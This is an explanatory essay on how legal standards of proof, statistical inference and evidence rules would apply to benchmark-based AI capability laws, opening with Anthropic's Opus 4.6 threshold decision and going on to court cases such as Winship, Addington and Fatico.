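When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, it handled a different threshold less strictly: the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to help, and in passages that thezvi quotes, the company described "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". It still concluded that the model was below the threshold and did not apply the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

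The decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In Anthropic's final count, none of them believed that the model could be made into a replacement for such a researcher within three months. Five had initially given answers that suggested it could. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. The blogger suspects that the follow-up reminded them which answer the company needed.

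The survey also asked whether replacement was more likely than not, which thezvi considers the wrong question. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the company would have recorded a unanimous no. Thezvi would trigger the safeguards at even a 10% chance. By the cost formula, acting at 10% is right if missing a dangerous model is at least nine times as bad as adding safeguards to one that doesn't need them. That ratio seems plausible for safeguards but much less obvious for a ban.

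On one of the remaining tests, a set of hard software tasks, Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24 out of 45, or 47%, against a threshold of 50%. With so few tasks, the standard error could be as much as 7 percentage points, so a score just under the threshold does little to rule out that the model's true ability is above it. On another test, which measures how much a model can speed up a program, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold improvement with an experimental setup, well past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with 40 hours of expert work. A company that had to prove its model was below the line could not have relied on either result.

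Anthropic replaced its policy later the same month. When it announced the new version, it acknowledged that models had approached its thresholds without clear evidence that they had crossed them, and that the science of evaluation could not settle whether they had. Anthropic had taken precautions in such cases, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to act. The new policy relies more on regular public reports on its models' risks.

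These precautions were voluntary, and each company judged its own evidence. The companies could also keep selling the models, so a mistaken classification cost them far less than a mistaken ban would. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development because of Opus 4.6. Thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but also thought it had not done enough to rule out the higher level.

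## How strong the evidence must be

Whoever has the burden of proof needs to know how much proof is enough. American courts mainly use three standards. *Preponderance of the evidence* means "more likely than not" and covers most civil cases. *Clear and convincing evidence* is stricter, and courts use it in some civil cases that involve more than money, such as accusations of fraud. For a criminal conviction, the prosecution needs *proof beyond a reasonable doubt*.

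### Reasons for the different standards

Samuel Winship was twelve when a New York family court found, on a preponderance of the evidence, that he had stolen $112. He faced six years in a reformatory. Justice William Brennan, in *In re Winship* (1970), wrote for the Supreme Court that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up a crime, even when the accused is a child. He reasoned that a conviction takes away a person's liberty and reputation, and that people lose respect for the criminal law if they suspect courts of punishing the innocent. Justice Hugo Black objected that the Constitution never mentions reasonable doubt, so elected legislators should choose the standard.

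Nine years later, the Court had to decide what Texas must prove to commit Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Chief Justice Warren Burger explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides. They share it about equally in an ordinary civil case, while society takes nearly all of it in a criminal one. The Court found a preponderance of the evidence too little to justify taking away Addington's liberty. But commitment isn't a punishment, and doctors and relatives can keep checking whether the patient still needs it, so the Court required only the middle standard. Burger also doubted that psychiatrists could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and dangerous.

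Suspending an AI model is like civil commitment in that officials can test the model again and correct a mistake. Burger's doubt about psychiatry applies more to AI laws that depend on predictions. A prosecutor might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, but whether a model solves more than 80% of a defined set of tasks is a question of fact.

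### How courts review an agency's finding

A department would usually make the first finding itself, and the developer could then challenge it in court. In a formal hearing, the department normally has to apply the preponderance standard unless Congress sets another. The court then asks whether there was *substantial evidence*, meaning enough for a reasonable person to reach the same conclusion, rather than weighing the evidence afresh. Without a formal hearing, the court usually asks whether the decision was arbitrary, a test that is about as lenient on questions of fact.

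Under this review, a court would probably uphold either decision on a score of 84, because reasonable officials could disagree about it. One might start with a flat prior, calculate an 82% probability that the model exceeds the ceiling and find a violation, while another might assume that only 10% of models exceed it, calculate 33% and find none. The developer's best chance to dispute the score is therefore at the department's own hearing. In court, it would do better to argue about what the statute means, because judges now decide such questions without deferring to the agency.

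### What probability each standard requires

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In the cost formula, that ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Dhami notes in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* that some judges and mock jurors also put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90% or higher.

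Other judges put it lower. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York published a survey of ten of its judges. The table gives their answers, including those for a stricter version of the middle standard that courts use in deportation cases. The last column gives the equivalent scores on the invented 100-task test, assuming a flat prior.

| Standard | Probability, according to the judges | Lowest score that meets it |
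|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | Just over 50% | 81 |
| Clear and convincing | 60% to 75% | 82 to 84 |
| Clear, unequivocal and convincing | 65% to 90% | 82 to 86 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 76% to 95% | 84 to 87 |

At 82%, the case against the invented model easily meets the preponderance standard. It arguably meets the clear and convincing standard too. The 82% is higher than every figure the judges gave for that standard, but it would fall to 53% if the prior were 20% instead of 50%. The case falls short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt for seven of the nine judges who put a number on that standard; the other two said 76% and 80%.

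The survey's figures are rough. One judge gave no number for any standard above preponderance of the evidence, and another put "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence at 90% but proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the stricter standard, at 85%.

*Legal Standards by the Numbers* (2016) describes a robbery case involving a similar level of certainty. The only evidence against a juvenile was an eyewitness whose certainty was "seven or eight" out of ten. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the finding of guilt by two votes to one, partly because of a 1971 survey of judges by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan. About a third of those judges had equated proof beyond a reasonable doubt with 100% certainty, a third with 90% or 95%, and a third with 80%. The majority said that very few judges, if any, would consider 80% sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with the third who chose that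 figure.

Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* also describes a less direct method. People listened to a recorded trial lasting about 40 minutes. Half gave a verdict, and the others marked on a bar how probable it was that the defendant had committed the act. Comparing the two groups roughly shows the probability people require in practice, without asking them to define the standard.

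### Why many lawyers refuse to give a number

The dissenting judge in the robbery case called the attempt to put a number on reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The judge thought that small numerical differences should not override a fact-finder's assessment of a witness. Schachtman Law's *Reinventing the Burden of Proof* argues that in most cases there is no principled way to calculate the probability of guilt.

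An essay quoted in Man Without Qualities' *The Embedded Epistemologist* (2017) objects that standards of proof concern how well the evidence supports a conclusion, not how confident a juror feels. A juror who is certain the defendant is guilty because of something learned outside the courtroom must still vote to acquit. On this view, an official's confidence that a developer is hiding a powerful model does not strengthen the evidence from a weak test.

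Some legal scholars would also have jurors leave part of their belief uncommitted when the evidence is incomplete. Jurors would then compare only their belief that a claim is true with their belief that it is false. A score from 20 tasks would leave much more belief uncommitted than the same score from 1,000.

A numerical standard of proof is harder to avoid in a case about a capability ceiling, because the evidence is a statistic and the experts will calculate probabilities from it. The choice of number would probably also matter more often. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York estimated that choosing between an 80% and a 99% standard would affect no more than one criminal case in ten, since guilt is usually either clear or very doubtful. If developers build models close to the ceiling, a larger share of cases will be hard to decide.

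### Why a 95% test does not mean 95% guilt

A model exactly at the ceiling has a 4.7% chance of scoring 87 or more on 100 tasks. Statisticians call this chance the *p-value* of a score of 87, and it is below the usual limit of 5%. The p-value is the probability of such a score if the model is lawful, but a juror needs the probability that the model is lawful, given its score. A juror who confuses the two might conclude that a model with this score is at least 95% likely to be illegal, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

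The juror needs a prior to get from one to the other. If true rates lie between 70% and 90%, as assumed earlier, and half of all models exceed the ceiling, a score of 87 gives a 95% probability of a violation. That probability falls to 68% if 10% of models exceed the ceiling, and to 28% if 2% do. The probability of a violation also depends on the prior when a 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 80%.

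An expert witness can avoid choosing a prior, as DNA experts often do, by reporting only how many times as likely the score is from a model above the ceiling as from one below it. Under the same assumption, that ratio is about 4.5 for a score of 84 and about 19 for a score of 87. The jury would then have to combine the ratio with everything else it had heard. However strongly it presumed innocence, the jury could not start from a probability of zero, because no evidence could raise that probability.

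### Whether a benchmark score is merely statistical

Even a correctly calculated probability of guilt can seem a poor reason to punish someone. In a standard philosophical example, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard attack a guard while one stands aside, and nobody can tell which one. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, which is more than any of the New York judges required. Yet few people think a court should convict any of them on that probability alone. Lawyers call this kind of evidence *naked statistical evidence*.

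Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the statistical evidence against the prisoner. Some say it has no causal connection to what he did, and others say it would be the same if he were the innocent one. An eyewitness who is right only 90% of the time avoids both objections, so a court that prefers the eyewitness may make more mistakes than one that relies on the statistics. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, whom *Fatico* quotes at length, objected on more practical grounds that if the law allowed judges to punish people on a very high probability, some would accept a slightly lower one, and then one lower still.

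A benchmark score is evidence about the particular model tested, not naked statistical evidence, because the model produced the answers itself and would probably have solved fewer tasks if it were less capable. The AI equivalent of the prison yard case would be a department destroying one of a developer's 25 models without testing it, because it knew that 24 of the 25 were illegal.

The prior is more troubling, because it depends on how often other models exceed the ceiling. This developer benefits if the probability of a violation is lowered from 82% to 33% because most developers obey the law, but the prior would count against it in the same way if most broke the law. A longer test is the best way to reduce the prior's influence. If the model solved 840 of 1,000 tasks, the probability of a violation would be about 97% even if only 2% of models exceeded the ceiling.

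### Setting the standard by its consequences

In *Burden of Proof*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (2012) rejects the idea that a fixed probability should decide these cases. He finds little justification for the 50% rule except that 50% is an obvious number and nobody sees a reason to prefer another. He also rejects the usual argument that high stakes justify a higher standard in criminal cases, because high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too, and the balance between two harms doesn't change when both grow by the same factor.

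He compares courts with doctors. A doctor wouldn't operate on everyone who is more than 50% likely to have a disease, or leave ten sick patients untreated to spare one healthy person an operation. The decision should depend on how much the operation helps the sick and harms the healthy. The cost formula makes the same kind of calculation for a model that already exists.

But legal rules also affect what people do beforehand. Demanding strong evidence weakens deterrence, while accepting weak evidence discourages lawful activity, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. He would set the threshold where the balance between deterrence and chilling is best for society.

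For example, a developer might gain $50 million if a model passes the 100-task test and lose $100 million if the department bans it. Building the model would then be profitable on average if the chance of a ban were below one in three. The table shows the outcomes for one developer planning a prohibited model with a true rate of 84% and another planning a lawful model with a true rate of 79%.

| Scores that lead to a ban | Chance of a ban at 84% | Chance of a ban at 79% | Models worth building |
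|---|---|---|---|
| 81 or more | 83% | 36% | Neither |
| 84 or more | 57% | 13% | Only the lawful one |
| 87 or more | 25% | 3% | Both |

The middle rule is best here, even though a score of 84 gives only an 82% probability of a violation, assuming a flat prior. The best limit also depends on the penalty. If the developer stood to lose $200 million, building would be profitable only if the chance of a ban was below 20%. A limit of 87 would then deter the prohibited model and still allow the lawful one.

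One possible reply draws on Brennan's opinion, in which he wanted ordinary people to be confident that the government could not convict them unless it was almost certain of their guilt. A standard that changed with each new estimate of deterrence would not give them that confidence. If the estimate included a small chance of human extinction, the standard might even justify imprisoning a developer who was probably innocent.

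Kaplow could answer that loss of confidence is another consequence to count. But someone would have to measure it, along with the number of dangerous models deterred and useful ones abandoned, under a kind of ban that no country has tried. His argument is more persuasive as advice to a legislature choosing a civil rule, because the legislature can adjust the penalty and the size of the test together. *Winship* rules out a lower standard for prison sentences in the United States.

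### What a developer near the ceiling knew

Reason reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover reckless violations. To convict a developer of one, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the model was above the ceiling and that the developer consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it was.

A developer's own test result of 84% is weak proof that the model exceeds the ceiling but strong proof that the developer knew it might. The 95% interval runs from about 76% to 90%, so anyone who read the result would know that the model might well be illegal. If the developer released the model anyway and a later test on 1,000 tasks confirmed the violation, the record of the early result could be the most damaging document in the trial. If the later test cleared the model, there would be no violation to punish, even if the developer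 had been careless.

Lower scores are harder to judge. With a flat prior, a score of 78 means a 28% chance that the model is above the ceiling, and a score of 72 means about a 2% chance. The law sets no percentage at which a risk becomes substantial. Whether a risk is substantial depends partly on the possible harm, so a 2% chance might be substantial if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if it could only draft contracts.

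The developer's response to the score would also matter. If its model scored 78, a developer that took the model out of use and paid for a larger test would have taken the risk seriously, unlike one that stopped testing and released it. But if the law prohibits possession, even the careful developer may be committing an offense while it waits for the result. A legislature could solve this by giving developers a short grace period if they report a borderline score and suspend the model, much as the nuclear test treaty excused tests that accidentally went slightly over its limit.

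Another weakness of recklessness as a rule for AI is that a developer who never tests its model may be unaware of the risk, and so may not be reckless. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, but the prosecutor then has to prove that the developer suspected something. A separate legal duty to test would be easier to enforce.

### One score in two proceedings

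Because the bill combines charters for AI companies with criminal penalties, the same score could come up in both kinds of proceeding. A legislature could match the standard to what each finding leads to:

| Consequence | Possible standard | Is a score of 84 enough, with a flat prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension of the model | Preponderance | Yes |
| Permanent loss of the charter | Clear and convincing | Arguably |
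| Prison, or dissolution of the company as a punishment | Beyond a reasonable doubt | No |

A jury could acquit the developer while the suspension stayed in force, because a violation can be more likely than not and still be open to reasonable doubt. For the same reason, a prosecutor could not rely on the department's finding and would have to prove the violation again.

Congress could not avoid the criminal standard of proof just by calling a punishment civil. Burger noted that in *Winship* the Court had refused to let "civil labels and good intentions" remove a child's protections. A suspension that the department reviews every few months is easier to defend as a civil measure than one that lasts until the company fails.

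Evidence that falls short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt can still lengthen a prison sentence. Daniel Fatico had pleaded guilty in a hijacking case, and the government argued at sentencing that he belonged to the Gambino crime family. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York put the probability at 80% or more and added four years to a sentence he had already received. Without that finding, it would have added no time. If a jury convicted a developer of running an advanced model without a charter, a judge might likewise impose a longer sentence because the model had probably exceeded the ceiling. Under later Supreme Court decisions, however, the sentence could not exceed the statutory maximum for the offense of which the jury convicted the developer.

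### Whether a court would admit the test

Before a jury hears about any score, the judge must decide whether the expert testimony behind it is reliable enough to admit. Federal judges use factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire lists five. Judges weigh these factors, and a method doesn't have to satisfy all of them.

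| *Daubert* factor | What an AI evaluator could show | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can test the method, or has done so | The grader catches known wrong answers, and new tasks give similar scores | No model has a known true success rate |
| Peer review and publication | Journals and conferences have published the statistical methods | The tasks may be secret, to prevent leaks |
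| Known or potential error rate | With a limit of 87, a model at the ceiling fails 4.7% of the time | The figure covers only chance |
| Standards that control how people use the method | A written protocol for prompts, tools, memory and grading | Evaluators use different settings, which change the score |
| General acceptance | Nearly all benchmarks report average success rates | Researchers disagree about what the average measures |

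The error rate would probably be the biggest problem. The systematic shifts that Jo and Wilson describe can come from the wording, the settings or the surrounding context, and they don't necessarily cancel out. Most benchmarks contain only one version of each question, so their results can't show how much the wording matters.

An evaluator could measure that part of the error by writing several versions of each task. Until someone does, an expert who told the jury that the test was wrong only 4.7% of the time would overstate its accuracy. Secret tasks are easier to deal with, because a judge can let the developer's experts examine them under a confidentiality order. The evaluator would then have to retire those tasks or trust the experts not to pass them on.

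A defense lawyer could challenge general acceptance by quoting Jo and Wilson's remark that researchers increasingly agree benchmarks are "brittle and unreliable". The prosecution could reply that this criticism mainly concerns what people infer from scores. A judge would probably admit the score of 84 as evidence of the model's success rate on the tasks the invented law defines, because estimating a rate from a random sample is ordinary statistics. An expert who used the same score to claim that the model could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" would need a theory connecting the score to that claim, and a judge might reasonably exclude that part of the testimony.

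These rules of evidence bind courts but generally not agencies in their own hearings. A department could therefore suspend a model based on a test that a court would exclude from a criminal trial.
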